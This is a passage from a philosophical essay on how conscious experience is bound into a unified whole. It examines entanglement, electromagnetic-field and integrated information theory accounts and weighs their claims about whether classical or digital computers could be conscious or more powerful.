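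Finally, an entangled system may be one state without being one subject. Chalmers reports William Seager's argument for treating it as one thing, which is that when two particles become entangled, they merge into something new, and in a sense neither still exists as a fundamental thing. PearLark admits that this reading is contestable. The particles still have their own positions and an experimenter can act on either alone, so the mathematics shows only that no complete description treats them separately. PearLark also considers whether a classical physicist could likewise count Einstein's space-time as one universal thing, and replies that this would add a feature that classical physics does not need. But the quantum equations do not need a subject added to an entangled state either.

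Pearce avoids that complaint by saying that the state is made of the experience, so the experience isn't added to it. He accepts that superfluid helium and superconducting circuits are therefore subjects, with very simple experiences. Physicists can also keep two photons entangled across many kilometres. By his reasoning, the photons should share one experience, which is almost as strange as the lighthouses.

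## The view that binding needs physical fields

Like an entangled state, an electromagnetic field can extend across a whole brain. Every charge in the brain contributes to one such field, and the warm, wet conditions that destroy quantum coherence don't break it up. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy argue that if experience belongs to this field, nothing has to join the contents of experience together, because the field is already unified. They have to explain instead why the field contains many separate minds rather than a single enormous one.

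In *Digital Sentience Requires Solving the Boundary Problem*, Gómez-Emilsson (2022) argues that today's computers have at most trivial experiences, whatever programs they run. He thinks fields do some of the brain's computing more efficiently than a program could, though he accepts that a Turing machine could approximate everything the fields do. His account doesn't require quantum coherence, so a machine that computed with ordinary electromagnetic waves might meet its requirements. Such a machine would probably still count as a classical computer, so his claim about realisation applies to digital chips but not to every classical machine.

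### Four demands on a boundary

The electromagnetic field weakens with distance but has no obvious edge. One could draw an edge wherever a band of weaker activity surrounds a region of strong activity. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy object that someone would have to decide how much weaker the band must be, and that any region complex enough to hold a visual scene would have smaller bands of this kind inside it. Other theorists appeal to shared resonance, as in *The Goo That Binds Us*, but then it is unclear why a choir singing in time does not share a mind.

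Gómez-Emilsson's *Digital Sentience* (2024) lists four conditions that a better boundary would have to meet:

- It is hard, so each content is either in the experience or outside it.
- It is causally significant, so it makes a difference to what the organism does.
- It is frame-invariant, so all observers agree on it, however they are moving and however they interpret the system.
- It is weakly emergent, so it follows from the known laws of physics without a new law for large systems.

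The argument for a hard boundary is that belonging to the same experience is transitive. If the red belongs with the roundness and the roundness belongs with the hum of the fridge, then the red belongs with the hum, and partial membership would break this chain. But someone who thinks unity comes in degrees would deny that it is transitive. Being close neighbours, for example, isn't transitive along a row of houses. The 2023 paper requires only a boundary that is hard at least some of the time.

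Causal significance matters because people talk about their experiences, and because natural selection could not have shaped something that had no effects. The requirement of frame invariance targets theories in which exact synchrony binds neurons. Whether two events are simultaneous depends on the observer's motion, so the unity of a mind bound this way would depend on it too. Gómez-Emilsson also uses frame invariance against theories that identify experience with computation, because he thinks what a machine computes depends on how someone interprets it.

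Gómez-Emilsson and Percy illustrate weak emergence with a traffic jam. The jam consists only of cars responding to the cars around them, yet it stops any of them from going faster than ten miles an hour.

### Pockets in the field

Topology is the study of features that survive stretching and bending, such as the number of holes in a shape. A long balloon twisted in the middle has two compartments, however much it is squeezed. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suggest that brain activity closes off parts of the electromagnetic field in a similar way, perhaps for a few milliseconds and over a few centimetres. Each of these "topological pockets" would be one moment of experience.

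If such pockets exist, they could meet all four demands. A point is either inside a pocket or outside it, and observers moving at different speeds should count the same pockets. Energy trapped in a pocket would make it vibrate at frequencies that depend on its whole shape, as the body of a guitar does, so the whole could affect each part. All of this would follow from existing physics. Qualia Computing's *The View From My Topological Pocket* (2023) presents the idea as an informal explanation, not a rigorous argument.

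However, nobody has identified the feature of the field that would form a pocket. On his blog, where the 2022 essay also appeared as *Digital Computers Will Remain Unconscious Until They Recruit Physical Fields*, Gómez-Emilsson wrote that he had no leading candidate. He provisionally defined a pocket as the largest region in which every point "locally belongs to the same connected space". A reader, Kevin Arlin, suspected this definition was ill-formed. Gómez-Emilsson agreed it needed much more precision, and Arlin added that it was not clear which space the pockets were supposed to be in. A year later, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy gave closed loops of field lines as an example and said they were preparing a technical companion paper.

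Closed loops have trouble with two of the demands. The first is hardness. Electromagnetic fields add together in empty space, and very nearly do so in passive tissue, so another wave can pass through a region of closed loops. A material has to confine the wave, as glass does in an optical fibre. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy point out that twisted magnetic fields on the sun can throw out huge clouds of matter, but those fields are locked to a highly conducting gas, and brain tissue conducts far too poorly for that.

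The second is frame invariance. A charge at rest has an electric field but no magnetic one, yet an observer moving past it measures closed magnetic loops around the charge's path. Observers agree about some other quantities, such as the square of the electric field minus the square of the magnetic field, in suitable units. A boundary based on one of these would be the same for everyone, but it would still need some connection to experience.

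The theory also has to explain why people's experience is at the scale of a brain. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy accept that there may be billions of pockets, some smaller and some larger than a human mind, each with a rudimentary experience. They suggest that only one pocket at a time encloses the activity of the brain's immediate memory, and that a series of pockets linked by this memory feels like one continuing person. This relies on a rule that any piece of electrical activity lies in only one closed pocket at a time. But they also allow nested pockets, and any activity inside an inner pocket is also inside the outer one.

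To test the theory, they propose mapping the brain's fields, looking for closed structures and disrupting one with targeted pulses. They expect this to stop experience for a moment, not just change its content. But the pulses would also disturb neurons, and almost any theory predicts that a large enough disturbance of neurons interrupts consciousness.

### McFadden's two computers

The biologist Johnjoe McFadden has argued since 2002 that the conscious mind is the brain's electromagnetic field. In *Computing with electromagnetic fields rather than binary digits*, McFadden (2025) describes the brain as two computers, one made of neurons and the other of the field they generate. Neurons signalling through synapses do most of the computing, without any experience. Their contributions to the field add up when many of them fire in step and tend to cancel when they fire out of step. The waves this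 produces interfere with one another and with the existing field, which McFadden regards as an analogue computation. Neurons already close to firing respond to the field through voltage-sensitive channels in their membranes, and this is how the result of the computation affects speech and movement.

There is decent evidence for the last step. McFadden cites findings that changes of less than a millivolt across a neuron's membrane can alter its firing, and a 2025 fruit fly study that found a channel that tunes taste neurons' sensitivity to their neighbours' fields. *Fields or firings?* adds that magnetic and electrical stimulation from outside the head changes experience, which would be surprising if the brain's own fields had no effects. But the stimulation also changes how neurons fire, so a theory that locates experience in the neurons predicts the same changes.

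McFadden also relies on research on working memory by Pinotsis and Miller, who found that the neurons representing a remembered item changed from trial to trial while the electric field stayed stable. They concluded that the field holds the memory. This doesn't clearly follow. The number of people on a busy street may be much the same every morning even though the people are different, but the number doesn't cause them to be there.

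McFadden thinks the binding problem "evaporates" if experience is in the field, because a field makes distributed information available everywhere within it. However, the field at a neuron's membrane is a sum of many contributions. A total of 4 could come from 1 and 3 or from 2 and 2, so you can't tell from the value at one place what each neuron was signalling. The pattern across the whole brain preserves much more of this information, but it is spread out in space just as the neurons are. If the pattern counts as a single thing because the field is one, the same could be said of the neurons, since McFadden notes that in quantum theory all matter consists of oscillations in fields.

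He also uses the field's unity to explain why people can consciously follow only one train of thought. This is unconvincing because one electromagnetic field carries thousands of radio broadcasts at once.

Engineers design chips to keep stray fields from disturbing their components, and McFadden thinks this is why present computers are not conscious. He proposes a hybrid machine in which ordinary logic circuits generate a field, waves in the field interfere, and field-sensitive components feed the result back to the logic. He admits that outside noise would be a problem and that nobody has a learning method for such a machine. He also expects the hybrid to achieve a general intelligence that digital machines can't, which is a separate claim about what binding is good for.

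His best precedent is an experiment at the University of Sussex in the 1990s. Researchers bred circuit designs on a reconfigurable chip for 5,000 generations, until one could tell two tones apart. The circuit needed some components that no wire connected to the input or the output, so it had probably come to rely on electromagnetic coupling. Selection can therefore exploit fields when nobody suppresses them. This doesn't show that the fields add much computing power, since a few lines of ordinary code can also tell two tones apart.

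### Experience and analogue magnitudes

Arvan and Maley (2022), in *Panpsychism and AI Consciousness*, give a different reason for thinking that digital machines have the wrong physics for experience. They distinguish analogue from digital devices by how they represent numbers. A mercury thermometer represents a higher temperature with a taller column, so one magnitude stands for another. A digital thermometer changes "72" to "73", and the new string is no bigger than the old one. An analogue magnitude can also vary in steps. A fuel gauge made of separate bars is analogue because more fuel means more bars.

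Brains seem to be analogue at least in part, and so does experience. As a sound gets louder, neurons in the inner ear fire faster and the experience gets louder too. Arvan and Maley assume a common form of panpsychism, in which tiny experiences accompany the magnitudes of fundamental physics and somehow make up human experiences. A brain would then have to combine these magnitudes in an orderly way to produce an orderly experience.

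The voltages in a digital computer don't rise and fall with the quantities they represent. The computer represents 7 as 111 and 8 as 1000, so a slightly louder sound may involve fewer high voltages. Arvan and Maley argue that any experience the machine had would resemble the static on an old television set, even if the machine behaved exactly like a person.

Arvan and Maley make their conclusion conditional on panpsychism. Even so, their argument seems to rule out a way of coding numbers more than it rules out digital machines. A programmer could represent loudness by the number of memory cells switched on in a row of 255, with seven cells on for a loudness of 7 and eight for 8. This is analogue by the standard of the fuel gauge. It also resembles a neuron's firing rate, which is a count of spikes. Arvan and Maley could reply that the finer details of each spike matter, and they cite evidence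 that a spike's shape affects what neurons compute. But they also say that nobody knows how a brain would combine the tiny experiences.

Their argument is about whether an experience is orderly, not what makes it one experience. An analogue machine could have all the right magnitudes and still contain only mind dust, separate bits of experience that don't form a whole.

### Computing with a soap film

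Gómez-Emilsson's argument about power relies on what he calls "holistic computing", in which a physical system solves a problem by settling as a whole. Suppose someone wants to connect three poles with as little wire as possible. She can place pegs in the same arrangement between two parallel plates, dip the model in soapy water and lift it out. Surface tension shrinks the soap film until it comes to rest, tracing a short network between the pegs.

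The general task, called the Steiner tree problem, is to find the shortest network that connects *n* points, adding extra junctions wherever they help. It is NP-hard. *P=NP* uses soap films to argue that P equals NP. Building the model takes a number of steps proportional to the number of pegs, and dipping and lifting it take only two more, so the soap film apparently solves an NP-hard problem in polynomial time.

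Four pegs at the corners of a rectangle 1.2 units long and 1 unit wide are enough to show what is wrong with this. Connecting them along three sides takes 3.2 units of film. Two extra junctions give a shorter network, with a bar between the junctions and two arms running from each junction to the nearest pegs. For the film to be at rest, the three pieces that meet at a junction must make angles of 120 degrees, and there are two ways to arrange this:

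- If the bar is parallel to the long sides, each arm is 1/√3, or about 0.577, and the bar is 1.2 − 0.577, or about 0.623. The total is 1.2 + √3, or about 2.93.
- If the bar is parallel to the short sides, each arm is 1.2/√3, or about 0.693, and the bar is 1 − 0.693, or about 0.307. The total is 1 + 1.2√3, or about 3.08.

The second network is 5 per cent longer than the first, but a film that settles into it will stay there. To reach the shorter network, the bar would have to shrink to nothing so that all four arms met at one point. The film would then be at least 3.12 units long, and surface tension pulls it back before it gets there. A film comes to rest at a *local minimum*, where every small change makes it longer, and this need not be the shortest network overall.

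Shaking the film hard might free it in this case, but the number of possible layouts grows quickly with the number of pegs. With as many junctions as possible, there are about two million ways to link ten pegs and about 2 × 10^20 ways to link twenty, although the geometry rules many of them out. According to *On Measurement and Computation* (2011), films work with fewer than about five pegs and fail with ten or more.

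In *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality*, Aaronson (2005) reports trying the experiment himself. His soap films could get stuck in networks that were not the shortest. Some contained a triangle of three junctions, which can never be part of the shortest network because removing one side would leave everything connected. He found no reason to doubt the usual view that soap films don't solve NP-hard problems efficiently.

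### Light, spins and untangled headphones

Gómez-Emilsson's more ambitious example is the optical *Ising machine*. The Ising problem has a set of spins that can each point up or down. Some pairs incur a penalty if they point the same way, and others if they point opposite ways. The task is to minimize the total penalty. With three spins and a penalty of 1 for every matching pair, the total is always at least 1, because at least two of the three must match. With thousands of spins and many different penalties, the problem is very hard, and the general version is NP-hard. An optical machine represents each spin by the phase of a light pulse and couples the pulses so that patterns with a low penalty lose the least light. As the power rises, one of these patterns should come to dominate.

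Gómez-Emilsson says that non-linear optics can solve the problem "very efficiently", and points to a 2019 talk by the engineer Alireza Marandi. But he also describes demonstrating a niche where optical machines vastly outperform graphics processors as a future step. Even that would not establish an advantage in complexity, because the lead over the best classical program would have to grow faster than any polynomial in the number of spins. An optical machine can also get stuck in a local minimum, as a soap film can.

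Another of Gómez-Emilsson's examples counts against his view. One can untangle headphones by analysing the knot step by step, or by making the surfaces of the wire repel each other so that they push apart. He reports that the second method was much faster than the many alternatives its developers tried, but they ran it as a simulation on an ordinary computer. He denies that such a simulation is conscious, so by his own account a digital machine can use this kind of self-organisation without bound experience.

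### Why a classical field should give only a polynomial advantage

A digital computer should be able to simulate any classical field with only a polynomial slowdown. Suppose a programmer divides a cube of space into small cells and stores the field in each cell to a fixed number of digits. The field in a cell at the next moment depends only on that cell and its neighbours, so the computer can update the cells one at a time. If the cube becomes twice as wide, it has eight times as many cells and a wave needs twice as many steps to cross it, so simulating one crossing takes 16 times as much work. The work grows as the fourth power of the width, which may require a lot of computation but is polynomial.

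A real field changes everywhere at once, so it could be enormously faster than the simulation. The advantage is still limited to roughly the number of cells times the work needed to update each one. If a field of polynomial size could solve the Steiner tree problem in polynomial time, its simulation could as well, and P would equal NP. (If the field needed random noise to succeed, the conclusion would be that BPP contains NP, which is just as hard to believe.)

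This argument depends on finite precision. If a field could hold exact real numbers, a single value could encode infinitely many digits, and some idealised analogue machines use this to solve NP-hard problems quickly. Reading each extra binary digit from a value requires halving the noise or doubling the signal, so reading a hundred more would require improving the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30. Chaotic behaviour is less of an obstacle to simulation than it seems, because one extra binary digit per simulated millisecond offsets an error that doubles every millisecond.

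All of this is an expectation based on known physics, not a theorem about nature. Aaronson, who surveyed analogue computing and a dozen other proposals, shares it. Gómez-Emilsson's own demand for weak emergence also supports it, because if a pocket does only what local physical laws make it do, a computer can calculate its behaviour from those laws.

### The costs of embodiment

In *Digital Sentience*, Gómez-Emilsson replies that complexity theory leaves out much of what an organism needs in order to compute. Flipping a bit and sending it to the far side of a machine may both count as one step, although the second can take far more time and energy. The extra time can matter, because a robot can't use a correct answer about how to avoid an obstacle if it arrives after the collision. The theory also leaves out heat, wear, error correction and the work of the people who build and maintain the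 computer.

His clearest example is a flat computer with *n* processors around the edge of a circle and a straight wire between every pair. It has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 wires. Any four processors produce exactly one crossing, between the diagonals of the four-sided figure they form, so the number of crossings is the number of ways to choose four processors, *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)/24.

| Processors | Wires | Crossings |
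|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 1 |
| 6 | 15 | 15 |
| 7 | 21 | 35 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 3,921,225 |

On a flat surface, messages collide where the wires cross. Gómez-Emilsson concludes that if every pair of *n* elements has to exchange one message, the resulting delays will eventually dominate the running time. Complexity theorists can miss this if they count only the messages, which gives an estimate of about *n*² steps.

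Handling crossings does slow the machine, but the delay grows only polynomially. Even if the machine stopped everything else to handle one crossing at a time, the delay would grow as *n*⁴ for *n* processors, whereas trying every possible answer to a problem typically takes something like 2^*n* steps. When *n* is 100, that is about four million crossings compared with 10^30 possible answers.

A better design also avoids most of the delay. The seven processors sit in a row, each connected only to its neighbours. In the first round, the first and second swap their data, as do the third and fourth, and the fifth and sixth. In the second round, the second swaps with the third, the fourth with the fifth, and the sixth with the seventh. After seven alternating rounds, every piece of data has been swapped with every other exactly once, in 21 swaps and without long wires that cross. In general, *n*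 processors need only *n* rounds.

Energy may be a better argument for fields than crossings are. McFadden points out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, while Japan's Fugaku supercomputer uses about 28 million. The two do different work, and he accepts that the source of the brain's efficiency is unknown, but he suggests that fields could save some of the energy and space that wiring uses. That saving could matter a great deal to an animal that has to find its own food, even if it didn't change which problems the brain could solve in polynomial time. Natural selection could then favor brains that use fields, but this would be equally true if the fields had no experience at all.

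## The view that binding is integrated information

According to integrated information theory (IIT), the unity of experience lies in how the parts of a system affect one another, whether those parts are neurons, transistors or patches of a field. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi first proposed the theory in 2004, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness*, and has since developed it with Christof Koch, Larissa Albantakis and others. They hold that a system is conscious if it acts on itself as a whole, and they use a formula to measure how far it does so. They conclude that an ordinary computer could do everything a person does without having the person's experience. This is a claim about realisation. They don't need the claim about power, and the theory's mathematics is evidence against that claim.

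### Measuring a whole

Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues set out the current version of the theory in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022). They begin with the claim that every conceivable experience exists for whoever has it, is specific, is unified, has definite limits and has an internal structure. They then look for a physical counterpart of each property. They take physical existence to mean having causes and effects, so on their view a unified experience needs a set of parts whose causes and effects can't be divided without loss.

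The loss is how much less the system's present state determines about its next and previous states when some of the connections are replaced with random noise. Suppose two lamps copy each other once a second, and both are now on. Both will certainly be on a second from now. If they had started in a random state, the chance of this would have been 1/4. IIT multiplies the probability of the next state by the base-2 logarithm of its ratio to that chance, which gives 1 × log₂(1 ÷ 1/4) = 2 "intrinsic bits".

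Suppose someone cuts the wire from B to A, so that A comes on at random. The probability that both lamps are on falls from 1 to 1/2, and the loss is 1 × log₂(1 ÷ 1/2) = 1 intrinsic bit. Cutting both wires lowers the probability to 1/4, and the loss is 2 intrinsic bits.

IIT measures a system's integration at the cut that does the least damage relative to the number of connections it could sever. With either cut, the lamps lose one intrinsic bit per connection, and IIT breaks the tie by choosing the cut with the larger total loss. The pair therefore has a *system integrated information*, or φ (small phi), of 2. The calculation for the previous state also gives 2. If the two results differed, the smaller would count.

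If no wire ran from A to B, cutting A's influence on B would change nothing, and φ would be zero. φ is also zero for any system, however large, in which some part affects the rest but the rest can't affect it. A network whose signals only travel forwards therefore has a φ of zero as a whole.

### Only the maximum exists

Many overlapping groups of parts in a brain have some φ, which raises the boundary problem. IIT solves it with a rule called exclusion, under which only the overlapping group with the highest φ exists as a conscious whole.

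Albantakis and colleagues illustrate this with three units, *a*, B and C. Unit *a* has a φ of 0.06 on its own, *a* and B together have 0.17, and all three have 0.13. The conscious whole is therefore *a* and B, and C is part of its surroundings. The same rule determines the scale. If groups of neurons over a tenth of a second had a higher φ than single neurons over a millisecond, the groups would be the real units.

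This gives the hard boundary that Gómez-Emilsson and Percy ask for. But suppose an engineer adds a wire from B to C that raises the φ of all three to 0.18. The wire carries nothing back, so *a* and B affect each other exactly as before, yet they stop being a conscious whole and become part of a larger one. Scientific American's *Can Integrated Information Theory Explain Consciousness?* describes a similar case, in which the people at a workshop communicate so intensely that the group's integration exceeds each member's. The group would then become conscious and its members would become unconscious "zombies". IIT's supporters can accept this, since human brains are presumably far more integrated than any conversation, but the theory still makes consciousness depend on facts that may make no difference to a person's behaviour.

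φ determines which whole exists. A second quantity, Φ (big phi), measures how much experience the whole has. To calculate it, one looks at every subset of the units and finds what that subset determines about past and future states. Each irreducible cause and effect is a *distinction*. Where distinctions concern the same units in the same states, a *relation* binds them together. Φ is the sum of the values of all the distinctions and relations, and together they form the *cause–effect structure*, which IIT identifies with the experience itself.

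One published example is small enough to check by hand. Six units form a ring, and each copies the state of the unit before it with probability 0.982. One unit is on and five are off.

- Each unit makes one distinction, worth 0.982 × log₂(0.982 ÷ 0.5), or about 0.956. The six add up to 5.74.
- Units two places apart share the unit between them, which is the effect of one and the cause of the other. A relation binds the two if they are in the same state. There are six such pairs, and four of them agree.
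- Each relation covers one of the two units that a distinction concerns, so it is worth half as much, about 0.478. The four add up to 1.91.

Albantakis and colleagues report a total of 7.65. When they connected six units in a richer lattice, with a different pattern of inputs for each unit, they found 24 distinctions, more than 600,000 relations and a Φ of 6,747. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) cites a value of 11,452 from the journal version of the paper for what appears to be the same lattice. With either value, most of the total comes from relations, so in this theory a rich experience consists mainly of binding.

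### A simulation with the wrong wiring

In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) applied integrated information theory to pairs of systems built from simple on-off units. In each pair, one system was a basic stored-program computer that exactly simulated the other. They concluded that the two could do the same things without having the same experience, whatever the simulated system did.

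*Only what exists can cause* (2022) describes four logic gates that form a single whole and a 117-gate computer that simulates them but has a φ of zero. A φ of zero means that some cut makes no difference to the computer's causal power over itself. A clock that drove the other gates and received nothing back would be enough to cause this. Small groups of gates within the computer do have some φ, but their cause–effect structures would be the same whatever program it ran. By IIT's standards, the computer is an aggregate of "dust", much like the mind dust that Pearce expects to find there.

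A desktop computer has billions of transistors instead of 117 gates, and nobody has calculated its φ. In *Consciousness* (2014), Tononi and Koch suspected that it would break up into many tiny wholes, because each component receives signals from and sends signals to only a few others. They thought that even a simulation of every neuron and synapse would have no human experience, just as simulating a star does not bend space around the computer. This comparison assumes that experience is more like gravity than like arithmetic, since a computer that simulates addition does add.

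IIT doesn't rule out consciousness in every classical machine, because its requirement concerns how a machine is physically wired, which engineers could change. *When philosophical nuance matters* points out that, on this theory, a system made of other materials can be conscious if it has the right network structure. An electronic brain could qualify if each artificial neuron were a physical device with the same connections as the original, even though a Turing machine could simulate its every step. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel goes further in *AI and Consciousness*, reading IIT as implying that some current AI systems are already slightly conscious and that people could easily design very conscious ones.

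### Unfolding a loop

A simple construction shows that other classical systems can solve every problem that integrated systems can, at least for tasks that take polynomial time. If they couldn't, IIT would support the claim about power.

Suppose a network has 100 units connected in loops and runs for 1,000 steps. At each step, the new state of every unit depends only on the units' present states and any outside input. An engineer can build a second network in hardware, with a row of 100 units for each step. The first row holds the starting state. Each later row receives signals only from the row before it, through the same pattern of connections as in the original network. If the original receives outside input at step 40, the engineer feeds that input to the row for step 40.

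If one row matches the original network at its step, the next row matches it at the following step. The first row matches by design, so every row does, and the last row gives the same output as the original. The unfolded network has 100,000 units, not counting those that hold the starting state. Its signals never return to an earlier row, so no group of its units can all affect one another. Its φ is therefore zero, and it contains no conscious whole for which to calculate Φ.

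Both networks perform 100,000 updates, but the original updates each unit 1,000 times and the unfolded network updates each unit once. In general, if the number of units and the number of steps both grow polynomially with the size of the task, so does their product, which is the size of the unfolded network. A program can also efficiently generate the wiring for each task size. Removing the integration therefore doesn't move any polynomial-time task into a different complexity class.

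Longer runs can take far more units to unfold. A hundred on-off units can pass through 2^100 states before they repeat, and unfolding such a run would take about 10^32 units. Loops are therefore very useful for tasks that need little memory but a great deal of time, as some in PSPACE may. The advantage comes from using the same parts repeatedly, which a conventional computer also does. Findlay and colleagues' machine contains loops and reuses its gates, but the machine as a whole has zero φ.

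IIT 4.0 also assumes that, given the present state of all the units, each unit's next state is independent of the others' next states. This assumption limits the computational power of every system the theory describes. A classical computer with access to random bits can simulate such a system by calculating the probabilities of each unit's next state and sampling from them. Simulating 100 units for 1,000 steps takes 100,000 samples. As long as the probabilities are easy to calculate, any problem the system can solve in polynomial time is in BPP, however large its Φ.

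Quantum versions of integrated information, such as Max Tegmark's, cover systems in which this independence can fail. Two entangled two-state systems can share two bits of information, while classical ones can share only one, so a quantum Φ might be larger. A larger Φ would not show that the system had more computing power than a classical computer, because Clifford circuits can be highly entangled and classical computers can still simulate them efficiently.

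### Can an experiment tell the difference?

Adrien Doerig and colleagues used the unfolding construction to object to IIT and other theories that make consciousness depend on loops. Scientists learn about other people's experiences from their reports and behavior. An unfolded network would produce the same reports and behavior as the original, so no experiment based on these could show that one was conscious and the other was not. Doerig and colleagues conclude that such theories are either false or outside science. *Time consciousness* and *When philosophical nuance matters* discuss the argument.

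The theory's supporters reply that they start from experience, not behaviour. Each researcher knows that she is conscious, and people can report when they see something and when they don't. Researchers can then compare IIT's predictions with what happens in people's brains at those times. The journal version of *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* presents any conclusion about computers and unfamiliar animals as an inference from the theory, which evidence from humans would first have to support.

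This is a good reply to the charge that IIT is untestable. Astronomers similarly apply physics that they have tested on Earth to the centres of stars. But human evidence could support IIT only if it favoured IIT over a rival theory that fits the same brains but counts the unfolded network as conscious. In human brains, the loops and the functions they serve occur together, which makes the two theories hard to tell apart.

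The argument is also uncomfortable for IIT because the unfolded copy of a person would insist that she experienced a whole garden at once, and would give the same reasons as the original. If IIT is right, the copy is mistaken, even though what she and the original say can be explained in the same way, by inputs and outputs. *Only what exists can cause*, which defends IIT, replies that only a system that exists for itself can truly cause anything, so the computer does not cause its behaviour as a person does. This is an unusual sense of "cause", since in the ordinary sense a computer with a φ of zero can still cause apples to be put in crates.

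*When philosophical nuance matters* adds that IIT's supporters and critics partly disagree over what counts as the same function. The critics compare whole systems by their inputs and outputs, but one could also compare how their internal parts affect one another. By that stricter standard, the two networks do different things. A functionalist could then agree with much of IIT, but would have to explain why the internal details matter to experience if they don't affect the output.

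### Integration that saves parts

An unfolded brain would be impractical for an animal. If each of the human brain's 86 billion neurons updated a thousand times a second, unfolding one second of activity would require 86 trillion neurons, and each further second would require another 86 trillion. We would therefore expect evolution to favour loops.

In *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats*, Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues (2014) simulated animats, creatures controlled by small networks of logic gates. The animats played a game like Tetris in which they had to catch falling blocks of some sizes and avoid others. To play well, they had to combine current sensor inputs with memory of earlier ones. As they adapted to harder games that needed more memory, they developed more internal mechanisms and a higher Φ, as the measure was then defined.

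Albantakis and Tononi (2015), in *Fitness and neural complexity of animats exposed to environmental change*, explain that high-Φ animats outperformed those whose networks were split into modules or only fed signals forwards because the integrated networks fitted more mechanisms into the same number of nodes and connections. For example, six units that form one whole have 2^6 − 1 = 63 non-empty subsets that could each make a distinction. If the same units form three separate pairs, each pair has only three such subsets, for a total of nine.

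The follow-up study also shows that the animats didn't need integration to master the game. Albantakis and Tononi selected some animats with a Φ above zero and others with a Φ of zero, all of which had reached the highest possible score in the same environment within 30,000 generations. They then tested whether the integrated animats would adapt more flexibly to a harder environment.

These studies suggest that when parts are scarce, selection tends to favour networks that share them, and such networks have loops and a higher Φ. This could explain why animals evolved integrated brains, without assuming that those brains can do anything a classical computer can't. An engineer with cheap transistors isn't under this pressure, so she can build a machine that plays equally well with no integration.

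### The conscious grid

Aaronson argued in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)* that a system can have an enormous Φ without doing anything interesting. If he is right, integration is not a sign of sophisticated processing. He used an older definition of Φ, which measures how strongly the two sides of a division of the system depend on each other.

His first example is a machine that multiplies a list of numbers by a fixed matrix. In the smallest case, it takes two numbers *a* and *b* and returns the remainders of *a* + *b* and *a* + 2*b* after division by a prime such as 7. Both outputs depend on both inputs. Given *n* numbers, the machine uses them as the coefficients of a polynomial and returns the polynomial's value at *n* points. However one divides the list, each side depends on the other as much as possible. CD players use related mathematics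 to correct errors.

Every division was then equally good, so the definition did not give a single value for Φ. Aaronson fixed this by repeating half of the matrix's rows. This reduced the mixing but gave a definite Φ equal to half of all the information in the system. He calculated that with about 10^14 numbers, the machine's Φ would exceed any plausible limit for the human brain.

A real circuit can't connect every gate to billions of others, but it doesn't need to. Aaronson's second example is an *expander*, a network in which every group of gates connects to a larger group, unless it already reaches them all. Three wires per gate are enough. Feeding the outputs back in as inputs also gives the network loops. The gates can be identical and do nothing except combine bits in a fixed way, and Aaronson is certain that such a network is not conscious.

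The newer definition gives him no reason to change his mind. In IIT 4.0, a system of *n* units can have up to 2^*n* − 1 distinctions and 2^(2^*n* − 1) − 1 relations. For nine units, the limit on relations is about 10^154. A real system need not come near this limit, but the six-unit lattice already has almost 900 times the Φ of the six-unit ring.

Tononi replied with a 14-page essay, which Aaronson discusses in *Giulio Tononi and Me*. Tononi accepted the conclusion and held that even a flat grid of XOR gates would be conscious. (An XOR gate outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.) Aaronson calculated that the grid's Φ grows roughly as the square root of the number of gates. Dividing a square grid of a million gates requires cutting about 1,000 connections, but dividing a line of a million gates requires cutting only one, so by this measure the grid is conscious and the line is not.

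Tononi argues from the experience of looking at a blank wall. The experience seems empty, but the viewer is aware of countless places, some near each other and some far apart, some to the left and some to the right. In his view, something physical must account for these relations, and a grid has the right causal structure to do so. Aaronson answers that the same reasoning would make a line of logic gates conscious, since a person looking at a rope also experiences places in order along it.

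Tononi also argues that science often overturns common sense, as it did when people learned that the Earth orbits the Sun. Aaronson replies that researchers need clear cases to establish what they are measuring. If a new thermometer showed boiling water as colder than ice, people would replace the thermometer. He adds that Tononi relies on a clear case too. Tononi counts it in IIT's favour that the cerebellum, which has about 69 billion neurons but seems to contribute nothing to consciousness, has little integration. If intuition can't establish that the grid is unconscious, it can't establish that the cerebellum is either, because the cerebellum might have its own experience that nobody can report.

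Aaronson is right about this inconsistency. Removing the cerebellum barely changes what a person reports, and IIT's supporters could cite this as evidence about the person's experience that doesn't depend on intuition about grids. But it shows only that the cerebellum is not part of the experience the person reports.

IIT can attribute consciousness to a grid even when it is inactive. *Conscious Causality, Observer–Observed Simultaneity, and the Problem of Time* reports that a group of researchers called IIT pseudoscience partly for this reason. The theory's supporters accept the implication because an inactive unit still affects what happens next. In one of Albantakis and colleagues' five-unit networks, switching a unit off raised Φ by adding relations. This follows from the definitions, but it will persuade few people who don't already accept the theory.

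The grid's behaviour is a clear counterexample to the idea that integration brings computing power, whether or not the grid has any experience. Aaronson also recounts that in the 1970s, the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that functions that mix information thoroughly can't be computed by circuits whose size grows only in proportion to the number of inputs. Valiant later discovered circuits of that size that mix information very well. So a function that integrates information doesn't necessarily need a circuit even slightly larger than that, let alone an exponentially large one.

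### The cost of calculating Φ

Φ is difficult to calculate, and people sometimes take this as a sign that integrated systems do something difficult. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. Each neuron can go on either side of a division, and swapping the sides makes no difference, so there are 2^301 − 1 ways to divide the worm's nervous system in two, or about 4 × 10^90. A computer that checked a billion billion divisions a second would need about 4 × 10^72 seconds to check them all. IIT 4.0 also considers divisions into more than two parts, and the exclusion rule requires a similar search for every possible group of neurons.

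A problem can have a vast number of possible solutions and still be easy, as when a satnav quickly finds the shortest route. Aaronson conjectured that even approximating the older Φ is NP-hard. He presumed that calculating it exactly is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to an NP problem, but only because calculating entropy already is. Neither statement is a proof about IIT 4.0. Some parts of the IIT 4.0 calculation have shortcuts. For example, Albantakis and colleagues can add up the values of all the relations without listing them.

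A brain can have a Φ without calculating it, just as the 400 philosophers include some largest group who would all get along, whether or not anyone finds it. So even if someone proved that Φ was NP-hard to calculate, that wouldn't show that an integrated brain has any extra computational power.

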